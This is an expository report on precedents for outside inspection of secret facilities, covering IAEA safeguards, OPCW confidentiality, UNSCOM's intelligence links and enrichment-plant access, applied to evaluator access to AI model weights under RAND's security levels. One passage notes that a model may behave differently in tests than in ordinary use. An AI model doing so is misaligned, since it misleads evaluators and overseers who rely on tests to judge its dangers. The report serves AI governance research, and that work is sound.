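# Precedents for outside inspection of highly classified or proliferation-sensitive facilities

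## The problem of checking what must stay secret

In an outside inspection of a secret facility, people who do not run it, and who often do not work for its government, go in to check something about it while its secrets stay protected. Governments have arranged such inspections since the 1950s, mostly for nuclear plants and nuclear weapons. An international agency counts uranium inside enrichment plants. For thirteen years, about thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched what came out of the gate. Legislators and safety engineers examine weapons laboratories that the public cannot enter. People who work on AI governance now study these arrangements as precedents. Companies that build the most capable AI models may soon have to guard them as closely as states guard weapons, and outsiders will still want to know whether the models are dangerous.

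In all of these cases, inspectors need access to check a claim, and that access can reveal the secret being protected. Suppose a country promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead, and its treaty partner wants proof that the object presented is a warhead. The partner needs only a yes or no, but the most direct ways to get that answer, such as opening the object or recording its radiation in full detail, would also reveal a good deal about how the warhead works. Inspection techniques for secret sites are mostly designed to give inspectors the answer they need while revealing as little else as possible.

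Secrecy can also hide violations. When a host (the party whose facility or object is under inspection) refuses an inspector access to a room, the inspector cannot tell from the refusal whether the room contains a violation or a legitimate secret. The host, in turn, worries that the inspector may want to see the room to gather intelligence for their own government rather than to answer the treaty question.

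### What the host guards

The things that hosts guard are vulnerable in different ways. Fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that drives the explosion in a bomb, is a physical substance, and the fear is that someone will steal it or a state will divert it to weapons. An inspector can weigh a can of plutonium without taking any.

A visitor with the right training can learn part of the design of a gas centrifuge, the fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium, by looking at it. That knowledge would help any country or group that wanted to enrich uranium. Part of a warhead's design can also be learned through its casing, because the warhead's radiation carries information about the kind, amount and arrangement of the material inside. Military plans and deployments interest mainly a rival, and they go out of date sooner than designs do. A submarine's position is of little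 use after a week, but a warhead design from the 1950s would still help someone trying to build a first weapon.

Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, are a computer file. A thief can copy the file without removing the original.

### Who comes in

International inspectors hold no security clearance from the host's government. Some work for a standing international body and others for another party to the treaty. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, so the inspector usually works for the state from which the host most wants to keep its secrets. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about 47% of the time, roughly ten times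 the rate in two-party treaties.

Domestic overseers with clearance include congressional committees and their staff, inspectors general and safety boards. Their government trusts them with secrets and can usually punish them if they talk, so they can see far more than a foreigner can. Their independence is open to doubt, however, because they belong to the same state as the facility they oversee.

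Expert reviewers are scientists and engineers whom a government or laboratory brings in for technical skills that the overseers lack. One example is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government. Such reviewers often hold clearances, as overseers do, so the two groups are not sharply distinct. But a reviewer's job ends with a report on a particular technical question, and reviewers usually have no power to compel anything. Outside evaluators of AI models mostly work on similar terms, at a company's invitation.

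### The nuclear rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, divides its members into two groups. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire one and accept inspection of their nuclear material. Article I forbids the five to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to assist, encourage or induce a state without such weapons in any way to make or acquire them. This makes secrecy about warhead design a legal duty towards the other members. Even if the United States were willing to show the inside of a warhead to an inspector from a non-nuclear state, it could hardly do so without breaching the treaty.

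The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, inspects nuclear facilities. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Its safeguards combine declarations, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check for diversion to weapons by comparing the declaration with what they find.

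The IAEA's safeguards system limited its inspectors from early on. The agency's 1965 safeguards document, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may request only the design information it needs and must carry out no more inspections than necessary. Inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff. Most countries' agreements now follow a later model, which kept these limits.

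Governments classify information to restrict access to it according to the harm its disclosure would do. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and puts nuclear weapon design in a separate legal category, Restricted Data. A clearance means that the government has judged it can trust a person with information up to a given level. To see particular information, the holder must also need it for their work, a condition known as need-to-know, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains satellites would not be allowed to see warhead drawings.

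The need-to-know principle is hard to apply to inspections because the holder of a secret normally decides who needs to know it, and part of an inspector's job is to look at things the holder would prefer to keep hidden.

### Model weights and the five security levels

An AI model's weights are the huge set of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) singled them out as the asset to protect because they condense everything that went into training: the data, the research, and computing time that reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both figures long since surpassed. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model, which cost little by comparison, and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The developer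 can neither monitor the stolen copy nor restrict its use. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had already leaked and could not be recovered.

Outsiders who test AI models usually get black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read the outputs. When prompting reveals no dangerous ability, the model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or the model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. The outputs alone often can't show which explanation is right, so many evaluators want more access. White-box access to the weights, internal states and information about training lets an evaluator retrain a copy to draw out a hidden ability, or examine the computation behind an answer. As with the warhead, the more informative check requires more access to what must stay secret.

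How closely a company must guard its model weights depends on who might try to steal them. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the kind of attacker a system at each level should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
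| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access but few resources |
| SL4 | Leading state services, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

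The highest security level, SL5, is defined in weaker terms than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks specified for its level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that a company would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

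They also disagreed about how many people could safely have authorised access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens. Each evaluator with white-box access adds one to that number. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes "organizationally approved access" under human intelligence, which would seem to cover an evaluator's access.

Later work has tried to turn SL5 from a definition into something a company could build. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a follow-up by Nevo, the RAND report's first author, proposed a US national programme ending in government-owned data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would limit physical entry to vetted people who are necessary to run the site, which on its face leaves no room for an inspector. But it would also have cleared outsiders check the security, though not the model, with teams from the National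 Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attacking strategically important AI systems every quarter.

A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, has gone into more detail. Staff of AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security figures take part in it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in March 2026. In it, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out requirements with long lead times. They want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

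The draft counts research, software, and the model's inputs and outputs as critical assets, along with the weights. It protects outputs, which include an evaluator's test results, because an adversary could use them to imitate the model. The draft also places fine-tuning and the study of a model's internals inside its most isolated zone, and allows only people at the highest of five vetting levels to enter protected areas without an escort. White-box evaluation at SL5 would therefore mean working in the most closely guarded part of the building. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet anyone well enough for that without government help.

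*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and added a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make models better. Weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and a narrow enough data connection makes them slow to steal. But an important insight may fit into a few sentences and be passed on in conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen. An evaluator who could not carry out the weights might still remember a training method, much as a visitor to an enrichment plant might remember a centrifuge part.

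No leading company is near SL5, the top of the scale, today. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The company could discount the grade because the reviewers had worked from outside, which is the access problem on a small scale. The grade is probably about right even so, since Anthropic's own risk report in August described state attackers with novel exploits as out of scope for its safeguards and said that no frontier developer met that bar. The nuclear precedents come from facilities that already had state-grade protection when the outsiders arrived, whereas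 outside access to model weights at SL5 still has to be designed before any company reaches that level.

### Four questions for any inspection regime

Any arrangement for outside inspection of a secret facility must settle four questions, and the answers depend on one another. For example, a host state can admit a rival's officer if the officer will see only a covered object, and it can show the drawings to a reviewer if its own courts could imprison that reviewer for disclosing them.

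1. Who enters? This takes in the visitors' employer, nationality and clearance, and whether the host may reject a name.
2. What can they observe? A right to enter a building may stop short of certain rooms, and an instrument may display less than it measures.
3. What leaves with them? Notes, photographs, samples and data are open to search at the gate, but memory is not. The rules also have to cover who may read the inspectors' report.
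4. What happens when the host refuses access? It may have to offer other evidence, or answer to a board that can impose penalties. It may also face no consequence at all. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically left formal challenge inspections, which one treaty member demands of another on suspicion, unused when the suspect had a great power as its patron.

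## Choosing inspectors and guarding what they learn

A host cannot search an inspector's memory, so it has to rely on choosing who comes in, watching them while they are inside, and holding their employer to a duty of confidentiality afterwards. The written rules are strict, but how well they have worked is harder to judge, partly because governments that supported the inspections were responsible for the best documented abuse, in Iraq in the 1990s.

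### How a state accepts or rejects an inspector

Under the IAEA's 1972 standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153), the Director General proposes each inspector to the state in writing, giving their name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to answer, and the agency can designate only people the state has accepted. If the state later withdraws its acceptance, the Director General cancels the designation at once. The agreement doesn't require the state to give a reason. The agency can propose someone else, and if repeated refusals impede its inspections, it can take the matter to its 35-member Board of Governors.

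Under the Additional Protocol, the 1997 model agreement that widened the agency's access, a state can no longer block an inspector by failing to reply. Article 11, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, gives the state three months to object after the agency notifies it that the Board has approved an official as an inspector. If the state does nothing, the inspector counts as designated. Article 12 requires the state to issue visas within a month of a request, valid for multiple entries and at least a year. The older agreement asked only for visas "as quickly as possible". At the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states. Iran signed it in 2003 but has never brought it into force.

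Under both agreements, a state can still veto inspectors, and it can use that veto to exclude experts as well as suspected spies. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country, according to IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi. The agency could still send inspectors, but fewer of them knew Iran's enrichment plants well.

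The host also learns in advance which inspectors are coming. The agency's notice of a routine inspection names them, and it arrives at least 24 hours ahead for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week ahead for most other facilities. The agency may carry out some routine inspections unannounced. The state may have its own people escort the inspectors, provided they do not delay or impede the work. Escorts can see where inspectors go and what they handle, but can't tell how much a trained engineer has understood from a glance at a machine.

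The United States added its own rules when it put the Additional Protocol into domestic law in 2006. Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars nationals of any country on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism, which has long included Iran, from entering the United States to inspect under the protocol. US government staff must accompany inspectors at all times, whereas the protocol only gives a country the right to escort them. The President must also conduct counterintelligence and vulnerability assessments at least every five years to check that inspections are not exposing national security information. Another section requires the government to give the owner of an inspected site the inspectors' names and titles, and excludes pricing, personnel and research data from the inspection unless the protocol requires them.

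The nationality bar probably does less for security than the rest of the statute, since an intelligence service can recruit someone with an acceptable passport. Withholding all classified information from IAEA inspectors, as the law requires, is a stronger protection. The law also keeps sites of direct national security significance off the list that the United States declares to the agency. Before the United States submits the declaration, the President must certify to Congress that every agency with a security interest in a listed site has examined it. The United States can exclude sites because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it chooses which activities to open to inspection. States without nuclear weapons have no such choice, even for plants whose technology they want to keep secret.

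### What inspectors must keep to themselves

INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to pass what it learns in a country to any other state, organisation or person, except that the agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors as far as its duties require. The Board's members are governments, so if inspectors find something wrong, diplomats from the host's enemies may see the findings. The host can ask inspectors to read particularly sensitive design information on its own premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna.

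The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency or to disclose confidential information they learn on duty. Article 15 of the Additional Protocol also requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, which the Board approves and periodically reviews. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that protect it, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The article doesn't set any penalties. The IAEA can dismiss an employee who discloses secrets, but it has no courts or prisons, so criminal punishment depends on a government being willing and able to prosecute.

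The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, includes more of the detail in its own text. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, so they often come across trade secrets. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs. Under the convention, a host may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. It may also point out equipment, documents or areas that it regards as sensitive and unrelated to the inspection.

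The OPCW classifies confidential information at three levels, from Restricted to Highly Protected. According to OPCW (2008) guidance for national authorities, the state that supplies the information has the final say on its level, so the host keeps some control over the information after sharing it.

Each OPCW staff member signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after they leave, a short time compared with the useful life of a weapon design. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Director-General to investigate promptly if there is sufficient indication of a breach or a member state alleges one. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The treaty sets up a Confidentiality Commission to consider breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation, and a draft policy from the OPCW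 Preparatory Commission included rules for this body. The treaty exempts the organisation from liability for what its staff disclose.

The OPCW used this procedure after an attack in April 2018 that killed dozens of people in Douma, Syria. Its investigators concluded in March 2019 that the weapon was probably a toxic chemical containing chlorine. About two months later, an internal engineering assessment of two cylinders found at the scene appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media. The Director-General opened an inquiry that July, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). Outside investigators interviewed 29 witnesses, and the organisation announced that two former officials had committed deliberate and premeditated breaches. Both declined to take part in the inquiry, and Russian and Syrian supporters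 called them whistle-blowers.

The leaked Douma documents exposed a disagreement inside the inspectorate. Syria, the host, lost no military or industrial secrets, and its government had good reason to welcome the leak because it denied using chemical weapons. The case also suggests that the rules protecting a factory's secrets can stop an inspector from disputing the official findings in public, a drawback of confidentiality that hosts seldom mention.

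### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) went into Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy the country's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It started without a regular budget. Governments seconded and paid almost all of its staff and lent much of its equipment, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. Chief inspectors had three days of training before a mission, and everyone else learned on the job.

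Iraq concealed weapons and records from UNSCOM. The commission worked out that the security forces hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and that they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine officer, proposed that Israeli intelligence supply commercial scanners and recorders for inspectors to carry. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, approved the plan in 1996. Inspectors recorded Iraqi radio traffic and delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The results came back too late to help with that day's inspection, but UNSCOM learned a good deal from them about Iraqi methods.

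In March 1998 the United States took over and replaced the portable scanners with automatic monitors that sent the traffic by satellite to the National Security Agency. Washington allowed only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. It passed on what it considered relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. Ritter resigned that August and publicly accused Washington of cutting off intelligence UNSCOM needed.

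US officials confirmed the monitoring in a January 1999 Washington Post article, which *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* (Klevnas) reproduces in full. They defended it by saying that UNSCOM had asked for help and that anything extra was a bonus. The day before, officials had called the flow of data a by-product of the inspectors' mission and denied any plan to use it to overthrow Saddam Hussein (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

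The defence has some force, because UN resolutions did call on governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and Ekeus said he had warned Security Council members in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also mean tracking Saddam Hussein. But once Washington controlled the data, UNSCOM could not check whether it was receiving everything relevant. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the National Security Agency's headquarters and inspect the raw material.

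In March 1999 the Washington Post made a more damaging charge, for which the evidence is weaker. It reported that in 1996 US technicians had installed equipment that transmitted pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had hidden antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* pointed out that this operation differed from the radio monitoring because UNSCOM reportedly knew nothing about it and the messages had no connection with banned weapons. Ekeus, Butler and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge.

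Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported two further allegations. Press reports based on sources in Annan's office said the intelligence had helped Washington target the Iraqi regime in the December 1998 air strikes. Ritter alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. Neither allegation is as well established as the radio monitoring, which the US government admitted.

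Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, and the inspectors left just before the December air strikes, weeks before Washington confirmed any spying. These dates suggest that the spying did not end the inspections. Its disclosure did far more to hurt the inspectors' chances of returning. For years Iraq had accused UNSCOM of collecting intelligence, and for a time it had refused to admit American inspectors. The accusation proved partly right, although Iraq had also been concealing weapons. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and Butler, whom Council members had criticised even before the affair, announced that he would not seek another term. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left.

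Inspectors did not return until November 2002. A UN review panel, quoted by the UK's Iraq Inquiry, warned that their absence had "exponentially increased" the risk of losing the assurance already gained. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had resumed work on banned missiles while inspectors were away. How much of the gap to blame on the spying is a matter of judgement, since Iraqi defiance, the air strikes and a divided Security Council would probably have kept inspectors out for some time anyway.

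The review panel, chaired by Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, told the UN Security Council that the inspectors' relationship with intelligence providers should be "one-way only", with governments giving information and inspectors giving none in return. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, adopted much of the panel's advice. Its organisational plan, in United Nations (2000), made most staff UN employees, whom Article 100 of the UN Charter bars from taking instructions from any government. The plan allowed experts paid by governments only in special circumstances. UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment, which would have closed the route by which the hidden antennas were reportedly brought in.

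Hiring inspectors independently of governments had a drawback, because governments had lent UNSCOM some of their best specialists, at least in the early years. People who have worked on the large-scale production of biological weapons come from very few countries, and a UN contract changes who pays them but not where they trained or whom they know. The reforms also had only a short trial, because UNMOVIC inspected for less than four months before the 2003 invasion.

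### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Much less is certain about Iran's accusation against the IAEA. In June 2025, around the time of the Israeli and US strikes on its nuclear sites, Iranian state media published what they described as captured Israeli documents. These supposedly showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated. The accusation rests on documents that Iran itself released, and Israel could have learned the names in other ways. For example, the Security Council had listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the best known of those killed, in a public sanctions resolution in 2007, thirteen years before his death.

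Iranian officials also accused the agency of using its reports to prepare the ground for the strikes. Grossi answered that the IAEA had reported no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. He had his own complaint, because the agency had concluded that Iran had obtained and analysed confidential IAEA documents. In the 1990s, UNSCOM officials suspected that Iraqi diplomats at the UN were passing on information about inspectors' movements, according to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum. Such leaks let a host prepare for questions and visits that inspectors hoped would be a surprise.

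Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law enacted in July 2025. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. Those security concerns could include leaked information as well as attacks, but by late 2026 Iran's public case was mainly about the attacks. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were hit again in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026.

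In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the sites bombed in June 2025. It lacked information about Iran's highly enriched uranium and had never visited the Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025. In the previous quarter it had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

Grossi's report that month urged "incremental steps" towards a return. Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat, but promised to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). At the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume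 at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that they were blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

Public evidence does not prove the leak accusation, and inspections would probably have stopped even without it. A report on which facilities survived and where the uranium is now would help anyone planning another strike. Even if every inspector followed the rules, the agency could lawfully give such findings to its Board, where the United States has a seat. Iran has also cited a US offer of rewards for nuclear information. Such an offer gives a host reason to worry about anyone with access, however honest the inspectors are.

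### Inspectors as a route for leaks

None of the established cases involves a lone inspector selling a host's secrets. In Iraq, information left through equipment and analysis centres that governments supplied, and UNSCOM's chairman had approved the original arrangement. In the Douma case, former officials disclosed the inspectorate's own papers. An industry insider carried out the best-known theft of centrifuge designs. A host worried about inspection would do well to ask who built the instruments and who processes the data before asking about the inspectors' nationality.

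The lack of proven thefts by IAEA inspectors is some evidence that the controls work, but its strength depends heavily on how many thefts would become known. The radio monitoring in Iraq went on for nearly three years before the US government confirmed it, and it became public because an inspector resigned and officials talked to reporters. The Douma breach became public because somebody posted the document online. A competent spy would avoid both kinds of exposure. A government that discovered a theft might also keep quiet, to protect the source that revealed it or to avoid disclosing what it had lost.

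As a rough calculation, suppose that inspectors carry out 3,000 verification activities a year, about the IAEA's current number, for twenty years, and nobody ever proves a theft. When *n* independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/60,000, or one theft in 20,000 activities. But this bound covers only thefts that come to light. If a fraction *d* of thefts come to light, the bound on all thefts is 3/(*nd*). With *d* at 1%, that is one in 200, or 15 thefts a year. Nobody knows *d*, and the trials aren't really independent, because one recruited inspector could steal something on every visit.

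The low rate of leaks also reflects how little inspectors usually see. The IAEA asks for only minimal design information, the United States shows it nothing classified, and hosts everywhere steer inspectors away from what they most want to protect. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if inspectors worked directly with the secret, as an evaluator with white-box access to an AI model would.

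## Routine inspection inside uranium enrichment plants

IAEA inspectors in uranium enrichment plants regularly walk past machines whose design they must not learn. Governments argued for more than a decade over whether inspectors should enter the rooms that hold these machines. A procedure settled the argument in 1983, and its main parts are still in use, with some later additions.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Most power reactors need fuel with about 4%, and a bomb typically needs 90% or more. To raise the proportion, a plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in centrifuges, where the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect many of them with pipes into cascades, which stand in long buildings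 called cascade halls. The uranium hexafluoride arrives in steel cylinders and leaves in others, either as enriched product or as depleted uranium, called tails.

Cascade halls are sensitive for two reasons. First, the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and uranium enriched to 3.5% has already had more than half the work needed to reach weapon grade, according to *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in the journal Science. Second, the machines' design is worth stealing. Pakistan built a plant with plans that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. An inspector who looks closely enough to rule out the production of bomb material may increase the risk that the design leaks.

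A compromise was possible because inspectors and hosts care about different parts of the hall. Inspectors look for misuse mainly in the pipes, valves and feed equipment, while the most sensitive engineering is inside the centrifuge casings. The IAEA does not need to check the rotors, bearings and other internal parts, as Durst, McGinnis and colleagues explain in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (2009), written for the US Department of Energy.

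### The dispute over the cascade halls

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. Their joint company, Urenco, ran plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England. Demetrius Perricos, an IAEA inspector who later led UNMOVIC, recalled in PNNL's interview transcript *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants* that Almelo refused to let inspectors in. They could work outside the facility, he said, but from there they could give no assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level.

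Governments also disagreed about what the inspections were for. The United States thought that safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty should deal with undeclared material and activities, but West Germany and Japan did not. The purpose largely determined whether inspectors had to enter the hall. Inspectors can do most of the work of confirming declared uranium by weighing cylinders at the edge of the plant, but to rule out undeclared production they need to see how the machines are connected.

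From 1979 to 1983 the three Urenco governments negotiated with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear inspectorate, also took part. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reconstructs the talks from documents released by the American, British and German governments. During the first year the Urenco partners tried to agree on a common position on the main issues, and sometimes failed completely. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate agreement with the inspectors on the rules for Almelo, contrary to the British and German positions.

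Walker concedes that shared ownership probably slowed the agreement on Almelo. He still thinks the outcome was better than a separate Dutch deal would have been, because a plant run jointly by three countries has some protection against misuse by any one of them. That seems right, though it is hard to test because nobody knows what the Dutch would have signed.

The negotiators could choose from many levels of access. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, a paper the United States contributed to the project, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) examined the options for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. They put together 290 combinations of instruments, ways of operating them and inspection goals, then cut these to ten candidate strategies.

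Gordon and colleagues considered having plant staff carry sealed radiation detectors through the hall while the inspector waited outside. The plant would have needed little warning, because no outsider would see anything sensitive. But the inspector would have needed a remote way to confirm where the detectors were and whether the staff were using them properly. Gordon and colleagues rated this the most technically difficult option and thought it might not be practicable. Of the measures they selected, only visual inspection could confirm that the equipment matched the declared design, and they offered no way to inspect it visually without letting the inspector in.

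The 1983 agreement gave inspectors limited entry to the halls, at short notice and a restricted number of times a year. It settled the measures but left the argument about undeclared activities unresolved. All six governments undertook to apply the approach to their present and future centrifuge plants, including the United States and Britain, which as nuclear-weapon states had no treaty duty to accept inspection. None of the six could therefore keep its own halls closed while its competitors opened theirs.

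### Counting uranium at the perimeter

Most inspection work at an enrichment plant still takes place outside the cascade hall, where inspectors check the operator's accounts against the cylinders to detect the loss of a significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA aims to detect its production and diversion within a month. For natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, and the goal is to detect diversion within a year, because the material would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

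To account for uranium, the plant operator adds receipts to the opening stock, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with what is physically there. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero because instruments have errors and some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes. If the difference approaches 75 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA may remeasure cylinders and look for uranium left in the equipment. If it stays that high, the agency may declare an anomaly and report it to its Board of Governors.

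Durst and colleagues describe inspections held either monthly or three to six times a year on random dates at short notice. They also describe at least one full inventory check a year, which can take ten inspectors five working days at a large plant. The inspectors weigh cylinders, measure the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off, and send some samples to a laboratory. They also measure the thickness of the cylinder wall, because steel absorbs some of the radiation.

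Inspectors measure only a sample of the cylinders. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), the Hexapartite approach aims to make the plant's whole flow of uranium available for checking and to verify at least 20% of it, chosen at random. If each cylinder has a 20% chance of being measured, and inspectors recognise every falsified cylinder they measure, a single falsified cylinder has an 80% chance of going undetected. If an operator falsifies five, inspectors have a 67% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten, the chance rises to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). To have a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies only five, inspectors would have to measure about 45% of the cylinders.

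Those figures assume that the operator cannot predict which cylinders the inspectors will choose. At some plants the operator enters details of each cylinder in an electronic "mailbox" before knowing whether an inspection is coming, and so cannot adjust the entries to suit it. The figures also assume that a measurement always exposes a false entry. The inspectors' portable balance is accurate only to within 1% to 5%, compared with about 0.01% for the operator's scale, so it could miss a small shortfall. Inspectors therefore often use the operator's scale and check it with weights kept under seal.

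Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, argue that accounting can't detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material at a large plant. Their best example is a plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. To keep false alarms at or below 5%, inspectors have to ignore shortfalls smaller than about 1.65 standard errors. For them to detect a real loss 95% of the time, it must exceed that threshold by another 1.65 standard errors, for a total of about 3.3. At a plant that processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with 1% uncertainty in the measured input, this comes to 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities.

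Enrichment plants should be able to measure their material more accurately than plants that handle plutonium, because uranium arrives and leaves in cylinders that staff can weigh precisely, whereas plutonium is spread through tanks, pipes and waste. But the measurement error still grows with the amount of uranium a plant handles, while a significant quantity stays the same size. Kuperman and colleagues also point out that the IAEA responded by adopting a looser goal, based on what its instruments could detect.

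Even accurate accounts cover only the uranium that the operator declares, so they could balance even if undeclared uranium passed through the plant. Inspectors have to look inside the cascade hall to check for that.

### Entering the cascade hall

The Hexapartite procedure for entering the hall is called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors typically use it 4 to 14 times a year, on dates the host cannot predict, and ask to enter within two hours of notifying the national authorities. Some countries do not allow these visits at night, at weekends or on holidays.

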